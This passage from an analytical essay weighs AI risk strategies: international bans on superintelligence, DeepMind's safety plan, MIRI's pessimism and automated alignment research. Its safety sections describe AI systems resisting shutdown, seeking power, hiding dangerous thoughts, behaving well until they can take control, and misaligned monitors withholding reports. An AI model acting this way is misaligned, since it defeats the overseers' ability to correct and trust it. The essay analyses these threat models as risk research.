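The 59% figure is too high if the routes share a cause of failure. Suppose all four need AGI to be at least ten years away. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, each route still has a 20% chance overall, and only how much the routes depend on that condition changes.

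| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the bottom row, four routes are no better than one. Four research programmes that all need another decade depend mostly on the same hope, that there will be another decade.

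Shared causes can also make a demanding plan more likely to succeed. If a frightening accident made governments readier to sign a treaty, pay for inspectors and keep enforcing the rules, the three events that a ban needs would tend to happen together. Suppose such an accident has a 50% chance, and each event has an independent 60% chance if the accident happens and no chance if it doesn't. Each event still has a 30% chance overall, but the plan succeeds 10.8% of the time instead of 2.7%. Critics who multiply separate probabilities to show that a ban is hopeless may therefore be underestimating its chances. They could avoid this by estimating the probability of each event given the others, as Cappelen and colleagues did for their four layers of protection.

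### Reasoning backwards from lucky events

In *Possible miracles* (2022), Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen listed 19 lucky events, or miracles, that might save humanity. For each one, they suggested asking what project would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. For example, a newcomer might solve a problem that the field's researchers, who numbered fewer than 300, had missed. That suggests recruiting people outside Britain and the United States, because the field had made even less effort to reach them. Or leaders of AI companies might want to be careful but not know how, which suggests giving them tests that a model must pass before release.

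Many of the events are outside anyone's control. For example, deep learning may or may not lead to AGI, and the inner workings of AI systems may or may not become easier to understand as the systems approach human ability. But researchers can try to discover such facts early and prepare to use them.

One of the hopes on the list has arguably come true. Wasil and Larsen thought that accidents before AGI might push companies to invest more in safety and less in capabilities, and in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic moved engineers to safety work. Nobody knows whether this will be enough, but this kind of luck was foreseeable, and people who had prepared for it could use it.

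A long list can also give false comfort. If each of the 19 events independently had a 5% chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one would do so would be 62%. But several events overlap, such as new researchers arriving and new researchers receiving better training, and others help only in combination. A slowdown in computer hardware, for instance, helps only if researchers use the extra time well. Wasil and Larsen did not make this calculation, and they worried that the word "miracle" suggests a chance below 1% and encourages people to wait and hope.

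### Luck as part of the forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave luck a larger role in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. In his story, aligning AI systems of roughly human ability turns out to be easy, or fairly basic precautions, such as training some systems to look for dangers in others, are enough. Safe systems then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help people find an alignment method that works for more capable systems, convince governments of the danger, or fix weaknesses in computer security.

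Karnofsky considered three main objections to his story: AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly, human-level AI might be hard to build without giving it ambitious aims of its own, or a few dangerous systems might defeat many safe ones. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. If each chance is just under 50% and the objections are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is about 12.5%, which roughly matches his figure of more than 10%. So his story could still have poor odds even if each objection is probably wrong.

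Karnofsky also argued that surviving by luck should be the default assumption, since a takeover is a fairly specific event. This resembles the argument Alexander rejected, that extinction is unlikely because it is one outcome among many. But Karnofsky concluded only that doom was not certain, and he took this as a reason to work harder, because effort changes the odds most when the outcome could go either way.

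He wrote that people who think only a miracle can help tend to conclude that nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant researchers. He thought many smaller things would help, including better computer security, monitoring and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some researchers preferred to wait for a breakthrough because they disliked this sort of work. He may have been right about their motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether the smaller things would be enough.

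Karnofsky's evidence that people can muddle through is also selective. He wrote that most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. A reader of *Success without dignity* replied with problems that people have not fixed, such as obesity and the harmful effects of social media. And a long, organized campaign eradicated smallpox, which makes it better evidence for imperfect effort than for luck. Part of Karnofsky's technical optimism is out of date, because it depended on the most capable models having had very little reinforcement learning (training by reward), and developers now use a great deal of it.

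### Long shots and miracles

A plan relies on a miracle when its supposed chance of success has no record or explanation behind it, not merely when that chance is low. A surgeon who offers a dying patient an operation that one person in ten survives can explain where the figure comes from, and the patient may be right to accept it. A faith healer who promises the same chance with no record and no explanation is asking the patient to rely on a miracle.

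It would be too strict to say that people have good reason to expect an event only if it is more likely than not. By that standard, almost every plan for AGI would rely on a miracle, at least according to its critics, since a ban needs rival states to cooperate and alignment needs techniques that may not exist. The principle against relying on miracles would then not help anyone choose between plans.

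A more useful test is whether a plan's makers have good reason for the odds they claim and have prepared for failure as much as those odds warrant. A plan with a 2.7% chance of success can pass if its makers admit the figure and keep working on alternatives. A campaigner for a ban relies on a miracle if she calls alignment research unnecessary because governments will surely stop AGI, but not if she wants the research to continue in case the ban fails.

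This test is harder for developers to pass, because they may get no second attempt. Russell compared living with AI more powerful than ourselves to putting the whole world on a plane that never lands and has to work perfectly without any testing. Developers therefore have to prepare for failure before they build, as Amodei did by promising to stop under certain conditions. But until Anthropic explains why it thinks it can build AI safely, outsiders can't tell whether its plan is a long shot or relies on a miracle.

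People may still have time to try something else if a ban fails openly, but they may not if it fails because somebody builds superintelligence in secret. Supporters of a ban therefore need good reason to think that governments would agree to one and that inspectors would catch anyone who broke it.

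## Whether AGI can be prevented, and for how long

A ban can work only if enough people cooperate. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for dealing with AI by how much cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can wreck it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only a few people with enough skill, money and determination to finish a particular job.

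Yudkowsky favoured local strategies. He thought halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible, and slowing one down requires a majority, which takes decades of work and some luck. He wrote that $100 million is hard to raise but much easier to get than global political change. He also thought the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, might determine everyone's future. If so, one careful team could succeed by getting AI right at the first attempt, before anyone built an AI to a lower standard. By 2021 he doubted that anyone could do this in time.

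According to the same chapter, a majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Whether a ban meets this condition depends on the technology. At present, developing a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which no lone researcher has. While that remains true, a ban needs the cooperation of the governments that can control the chips, but it can survive even if many individuals want to break it.

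If one company stops developing AGI, its competitors can continue, and the same goes for countries. Steven Byrnes makes this point in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, in reply to the common suggestion that "we" will just stop if AGI looks too risky. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

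### How a ban would work

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, which has since shifted from technical research to arguing for a halt. Their paper includes a draft treaty detailed enough to show what a ban would require of people.

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first executive council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Its director-general could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

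The main limit applies to training, the process that adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the draft sets its rules by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
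| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using the models they already had. The pause in Sanders's bill would start at 10^25 operations, ten times the training limit here.

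To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, even at its full theoretical speed, would need two years to carry out 10^24 operations, but it would pass 10^22 in about a week. This makes the middle tier much harder to police than the top one.

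Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and give people more freedom in how they used the chips.

The draft would also restrict research. Better algorithms make models more capable without more chips, so AI could still advance under a limit on computation alone. Governments would prohibit work that advances general AI or undermines the inspections, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview them and to protect those who report violations. They admit that restricting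 research is normally a bad idea.

Violators would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use "other means" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage and military force. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

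The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success by the alignment field in solving the problems it takes on, and agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. The treaty therefore depends, like the October 2025 statement, on someone doing safety research in the meantime.

### Superintelligence or AGI

The treaty's title mentions only superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research. The physicist Anthony Aguirre openly argues for preventing AGI as well as superintelligence in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The two proposals are more alike than their titles suggest, because a limit below the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would also block most routes to AGI.

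Aguirre bases his case on what happens if nobody stops. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay, he lists four ways a race to AGI could end: someone stops it by agreement or force, one side wins and prevents the others from continuing, the racers destroy one another's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks winning is an illusion, because the winner would have to disarm its rivals, and nuclear-armed governments that saw this coming would try to steal or destroy the system first. If several racers reach superintelligence together, he expects the AI systems to end up in control.

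That leaves stopping the race as the only good ending, but an agreement to stop can be desirable without being likely. The obstacle, as Aguirre himself describes it, is that whenever someone proposes caution, others object that the rival will rush ahead. His list also omits the possibility that all the racers reach a technical plateau, the first of the survival stories described by Cappelen and colleagues, in which case nobody would need to win or to stop.

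### Where a ban could break down

A country outside the treaty could keep developing AGI. Scher and colleagues reply that if the United States and China led the coalition, nearly every other state would join, since members would get security and access to AI infrastructure while outsiders could get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. This is convincing for most countries, but less so for a nuclear-armed state that already has many chips, because the coalition's last resort would be to attack it. The reply also depends on both great powers joining. If either stayed out, the treaty would lose one of its two leading enforcers and face the most dangerous outsider possible.

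A member could also cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues would search for every large store of chips, including those sold before the treaty, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They thought in 2025 that governments probably did not have large secret facilities yet, but might build them once they saw what superintelligence could do for them. Under the draft, the executive council must approve challenge inspections (visits at short notice to suspected sites) by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, as both did with nuclear weapons.

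Breaking the treaty openly might be quicker than cheating in secret. The treaty leaves chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and a government that seized the monitored data centres could start training new models at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place because they thought this would be politically easier, but they concede that it may not be the best balance.

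Better algorithms are a slower threat but probably a more serious one. According to the estimates they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. On that trend, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would need about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and those 16 unmonitored chips could produce it in under a month. Sudden advances are worse because they give little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

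Scher and colleagues would restrict the research and lower the limits when necessary. That could slow the trend a lot, since much of the progress comes from well-funded teams that experiment on large clusters. But an idea is far easier to hide than a data centre, and they acknowledge that the treaty would not be robust if somebody found a way to build AI with much less computation. They think the plan would be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that waiting would weaken it. Once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

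Finally, governments may change their minds. A legislature can repeal a national ban, and states can leave a treaty or stop paying for inspectors. The paper offers the least help with this problem. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they accept that this may not be practical. They write that leaders who suspect a covert project is about to succeed may decide that abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves is the smaller risk. A false rumour could have the same effect.

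### What earlier restraint achieved

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that history books focus on the movements that changed something and leave out most of the others. The same caution applies to famous treaties, but three cases are useful because each resembles AI in a different way.

Much of the draft by Scher and colleagues is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and today nine do. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees to allies that might otherwise have built a bomb. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, and the hope is that the same will be true of AI chips. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and acquired the bomb,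 and North Korea signed, left and then tested one. The world has survived these failures because a few more nuclear states did not mean human extinction, but Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once.

Without verification, a state can join a weapons ban and secretly break it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a vast secret programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Germs can be grown in ordinary-looking laboratories, so, like AI algorithms, they are harder to monitor than AI chips. If dangerous AI ever needs only a small cluster and a clever idea,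 biological weapons will be the more relevant precedent, and states could evade a ban on AI in the same way.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, gives a more hopeful example. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The pause worked partly because it was short, the experts were few, and no industry had yet put billions of dollars into the technique. A pause on AI would have to last longer, include many more experts, and halt work in which companies have already invested billions. The biologists could also say what would end their pause, because they had containment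 methods almost ready to use, while alignment researchers can't yet say what would end a pause on AI.

These cases all concern things people had already made or were starting to make. Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as an example of banning something before it exists. But armies had other ways of winning battles and lost little by forgoing these lasers, whereas the companies trying to build superintelligence expect it to be the most valuable product in history.

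### How long a ban might last

Any ban could collapse, so its supporters should estimate the chance that it lasts a given number of years, not just the chance that it "works". Suppose a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%, and its chance of surviving thirty is about 40%. The table uses invented yearly figures to show how much the chance of survival depends on them.

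| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |

The nuclear treaty has stood for 56 years, but this is weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold for decades. Such a ban would fail the first time anyone built a superintelligence. By the same standard, the nuclear treaty failed after four years, when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The treaty's long life might suggest a 1% or 2% chance of failure per year, but that estimate leaves out India's test.

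Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification. A new treaty may be most fragile at the start, before inspectors have gained experience and governments have got used to the rules. But more efficient algorithms raise the risk over time, because they reduce the computing power needed to build AGI. If the yearly risk began at 1% and rose by one percentage point every year, the ban would have a 57% chance of lasting ten years but only about a 0.5% chance of lasting thirty. A ban that is gradually weakening could therefore appear to work for most of a decade.

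These figures affect p, the probability that prevention succeeds. If governments have a 30% chance of adopting a ban and it then has a 40% chance of lasting thirty years (both numbers are invented), p for that period is 12%. An estimate of p needs to state a period, because any fixed yearly risk of collapse eventually brings p close to zero. A ban might still be well worth having for the delay, but a supporter who expects it to last only twenty or thirty years is relying on people to make AGI safe in that time.

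### The politics at the end of 2026

Support for a ban was broader in 2026 than most people in the field had expected a few years earlier. The October 2025 statement attracted tens of thousands of signatures, and Miotti lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. But unlike a poll, a petition counts only the people who agree, and signatories weren't asked what they would give up, such as better medicines or a lead over China.

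In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Nobody can safely test for that ability by building the system. In practice, the ban would therefore depend on the bill's other main provision, which would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that might contribute to superintelligence. The treaty by Scher and colleagues also defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, but its numerical limits make it easier to enforce.

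More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's backing. Parliament had scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further. The government had also rejected a much milder measure, a "kill switch" to shut down an AI model in an emergency. Burnham was more receptive on 30 November, when he promised to seek a G20 agreement, but that promise did not commit him to a ban.

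The American proposal came from Senator Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar. Like Sobel's bill, it would require the government to seek a worldwide treaty. In September, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, said neither bill was likely to pass, partly because a Republican Congress was unlikely to defy the White House on AI. The Democrats' victory in November weakens that reason, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems had sponsors from both parties, which suggests that Congress is more willing to regulate AI than to stop it.

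Miotti took encouragement from Vice President J.D. Vance, who told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The administration has not made this advice policy, and Trump has played down the danger and boasted that the US is ahead of China.

China's position is harder to read. *AI Bill* (2026), published in the minor outlet Stanisland Magazine, reports that President Xi Jinping spoke at a conference in Shanghai of AI that would "always remain under human control", which could be a demand or a reassurance. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's first essay on pacing by condemning fearmongering and confrontation. The remarks don't rule out a treaty, but they include no offer to stop anything. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments are still a long way from a joint council whose inspectors could enter either country's data centres.

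Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe it would appear if leaders understood the risk, and they suggest approaching the full ban in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. The stages are sensible, and a G20 agreement could be one of them. It is more doubtful that understanding the risk would create the political will. Burnham took his own institute's warning to Parliament, so he presumably understands it, yet his government opposed a ban. A leader can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still refuse to stop first, for fear that a rival won't follow.

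A disaster might change this faster than any argument. At an event in Westminster the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Stuart Russell told an audience that included MPs that there was a serious chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems. He regards this as the best realistic case if governments don't regulate AI, with the alternative being an irreversible loss of control. He dismissed the idea that everything would magically turn out well. A catastrophe that people survived could well lead to the treaty that warnings have not produced. But by then somebody would have built a system capable of causing such a catastrophe, and inspectors would have to control that system and every copy of it, as well as the training of its successors.

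## Whether AGI can be made safe

Safety research helps only if it can raise s, the chance of an acceptable outcome once somebody has built AGI. Nobody can measure s yet, so people argue about it from plans, theory and the behaviour of weaker systems. They also have different systems in mind. Google DeepMind's researchers have written a plan for systems about as capable as the best human professionals, while the most pessimistic critics are thinking of superintelligence. A plan that works for human-level systems could fail for superintelligence.

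### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that equals or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave superintelligence for later. They also exclude harms for which no single person or system is at fault, because they think those need new norms and institutions more than engineering.

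They do cover misuse, in which a user deliberately sets an AI to do harm. The company would test each model for dangerous capabilities. If it found any, it would restrict access, watch for abuse and guard the model against theft, and its own staff would then test these precautions by trying to misuse the model. This protects people only from that company's model. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, if a rival releases an equally capable model without the precautions, a criminal can use that instead.

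The other danger is misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The first defence is to train a model with the right aims. Trainers must tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes hard when the model knows more than they do. Shah and colleagues therefore propose "amplified oversight", using AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle mistake, the other earns a reward for exposing it, and the judge only has to follow the explanation. Trainers would also search for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly, and train it on those.

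The second line of defence is designed for when the first has failed. The company treats the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting what it can reach and recording what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one that uses more.

Two lines of defense are safer than one, but both could fail for the same reason. The monitors would also be AI systems, so one flaw in training could affect both the model and its monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it detects.

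They also list the arguments a developer could use to show that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to do severe harm, but they expected that argument to stop applying soon. It could argue that it understands the system's inner workings well enough to rule out harm, but they considered this a long way off. It could point to the training, but would then have to show that the training covered enough of the situations the system will meet. The remaining argument is that people would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time, so a lot depends on monitoring for the next few generations of AI.

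### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on five assumptions about how AGI will arrive. In the table, the consequences listed for the first and last assumptions come from Shah and colleagues, and the other three are inferences.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Developers keep using the current paradigm of learning and search with more and more computation and data | If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance but so does the danger; if a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans no longer apply |
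| AI will not stop improving at the human level | People could go on checking its work themselves |
| The date of AGI is uncertain, and could be as early as 2030 | If AGI were certain to be decades away, slower research with stronger guarantees would have been a better investment |
| AI that does research might make AI progress accelerate | Researchers would have more time to notice problems and fix them |
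| Capabilities do not make large jumps, relative to the computation and research effort that go into them | A system could arrive with a serious flaw that nobody had foreseen |

Three of the five assumptions are cautious, so the plan is merely wasteful if they are wrong. The plan becomes dangerous if developers switch to a new paradigm or capabilities jump.

Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They argue that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because the work divides into many small problems and solving one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. AI systems have sometimes acquired a narrow skill suddenly, but scores on broad tests have risen fairly smoothly.

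But this assumption concerns inputs, not the calendar, and the inputs could grow very quickly once AI does the research. Shah and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort. Then

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to efficiency (I = cA), and the growth rate becomes θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate of λ/β is 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which points to a slowdown. In four other areas of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not significantly.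 The model ignores the computation that experiments need, which leads it to overstate the acceleration. It also ignores new chips, which has the opposite effect.

If, for example, automated research produced five years of progress in six months, capabilities might still rise in small steps, but a team that needed three months to study each new model would not have time for most of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually have to do most of the safety work as well.

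In bootstrapping, each aligned system helps to align its successor. Only the first line of defence, alignment, makes this possible, because an aligned model will do its best to align the next one. Oversight may keep a misaligned model from doing severe damage, but it can't make the model do good research, and it may not detect sabotage in work that nobody has done before. So good oversight might get people safely through the first years of AGI, but getting from there to superintelligence requires alignment to work.

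The plan doesn't rely on a miracle for AGI, if the test is whether its makers have reasons for their hopes and have prepared for failure. They state their assumptions, and they include a second line of defense because the first may fail. For superintelligence, they propose bootstrapping and have prepared little in case it goes wrong.

### Why training may not fix a system's goals

MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives the pessimists' case. The institute's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively.

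The argument is that an AI able to complete a long and difficult project has to keep adapting when something gets in its way, as a chess program changes its plan after every unexpected move and still plays to win. Being switched off or having its goal changed would get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist both, even if it has no survival instinct. It also has a reason to seek power and resources, because they help with most goals. The persistence that makes such a system useful also makes it extremely dangerous if its goals are bad.

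Developers can't write goals directly into a model. They adjust its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, so good behaviour doesn't show that the model shares its developers' goals. A model that learns to give answers people like may have become honest, or may have become good at telling people what they want to hear. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led people to nutritious food before junk food existed.

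Looking inside the model would help, but researchers still understand little of what they find there. MIRI doubts that better tools would be enough, because the planning ability that makes a system dangerous also makes it useful. Training a model not to have dangerous thoughts may also teach it to hide them. Shah and colleagues share this concern and suggest that developers may want to avoid training on what their monitors detect.

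This argument shows that an AI could behave well in training and still have bad goals, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that bad goals are nearly certain. Developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they produce and change the selection process when they see problems. Evolution also succeeded in part, since most people who like junk food also love their children, which is fairly close to what evolution selected for. MIRI would reply that fairly close isn't good enough when the system is far more powerful than we are. That may be right, but this argument doesn't establish it.

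### The first critical try

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them. MIRI thinks this method will stop working when a system is able to take control, because the people who should learn from the failure may be dead. The essay calls the first such system the "first critical try". Earlier tests may not reveal how it will behave, because a system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until it could take control. Similarly, if you want to know whether someone would abuse power, you learn little by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

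Assuming that capabilities grow smoothly doesn't answer this objection, because a system's opportunity to take control could arrive all at once even if its abilities improved gradually. A prisoner may dig a tunnel a few centimetres every day, but he can escape only on the day he finishes it.

Evidence from weaker systems still has some value, because these systems get real opportunities to do smaller wrongs and researchers can see whether they take them. MIRI accepts that the first systems to attempt deception are bad at it, and worries that this will falsely reassure people. But clumsy deception also gives researchers something to study while mistakes are still survivable.

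Developers could also try to deny an AGI the opportunity to do harm. MIRI objects that an AI locked away thoroughly enough to be harmless would be useless. That is true of complete isolation, but banks get plenty of useful work from employees they don't trust with the keys to the vault. The comparison is reasonable for a system of roughly human ability but poor for a superintelligence, which might get around limits in ways no person would think of.

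MIRI and DeepMind's researchers disagree most about how much people can achieve with systems that cannot yet take over. If those systems can help align stronger ones, researchers may get a lot of useful practice before the first critical try. MIRI considers such plans unsound because it thinks nobody should trust an unaligned AI with work as complex as alignment research.

The essay also argues that a crash programme is unlikely to succeed, because few people can tell a good proposal from a lethal one, and a government would struggle to find them among the many who claim they can. This is a reason to doubt that research will succeed quickly, but not a reason to abandon it. MIRI thinks several generations of researchers may need to work on the problem, and wants a halt to give them time.

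### No guarantee, but less risk

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people will never find a design for a controlled superintelligence because none is possible. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and required complete certainty.

He distinguished four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

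- **Explicit:** the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit:** the car pulls over at the first safe place.
- **Aligned:** the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- **Delegated:** the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger could do with some exercise.

Yampolskiy concluded that people can trade some control over an AI for safety, or the reverse, but can't have both in full. For example, a self-driving car that takes every order literally may get its passenger killed, while one that decides everything leaves the passenger with no control.

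He offered a proof that explicit control is impossible. If an AI is ordered to disobey, it disobeys whether it follows the order or not, so either way it is out of control. This proves very little, because no servant can carry out an order that contradicts itself, and failing to do so harms nobody. A machine that replied that the order made no sense would be under control for every practical purpose.

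Yampolskiy's evidence from other fields is more serious, but it also concerns perfection. No general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will follow a given set of rules. But engineers only need to check the program in front of them, and they can try to design it to be checkable. Yampolskiy accepts that they can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. He also cites a theorem that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates, and infers that people can't control a mind they can't model. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and doesn't rule out a cruder one that works fairly well.

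Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, it follows only that s, the chance that AGI is safe if prevention fails, is below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p, the chance that prevention succeeds, is 0.5 and that research raises s from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 35% to 20%, even though safety is still not guaranteed. Yampolskiy writes that where existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity does either survive or not, but the probability of survival can still rise or fall. He seems to accept this, because he ends by calling for more funding and says that researchers can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts".

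A better argument for his pessimism is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe for as long as it existed. If control had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. But if research cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 90%, and the risk could be reduced further during the century.

Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof is on those who say the problem is solvable, and that they should meet it before anyone devotes many resources to a solution. He quotes two people who disagree. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that well-defined problems about algorithms usually either get solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so we can learn little from early failures. He added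 that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI. In that case, research that failed to make AGI safer would still make prevention more likely to succeed.

Shah and colleagues, writing five years after Yampolskiy, think overseers have enough advantages to supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, even if the same methods would fail with a superintelligence. They don't claim to have refuted the worst case.

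### Automated alignment research

People can now test whether AI can help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten known failings of AI models, including deception, power seeking, giving in to a user's false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests.

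For each failing, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. The score combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

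The leading method for each of the ten failings also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failing.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failings. Each had up to eight hours. The automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the humans. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison wasn't fair. The humans got one attempt and no feedback, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck.

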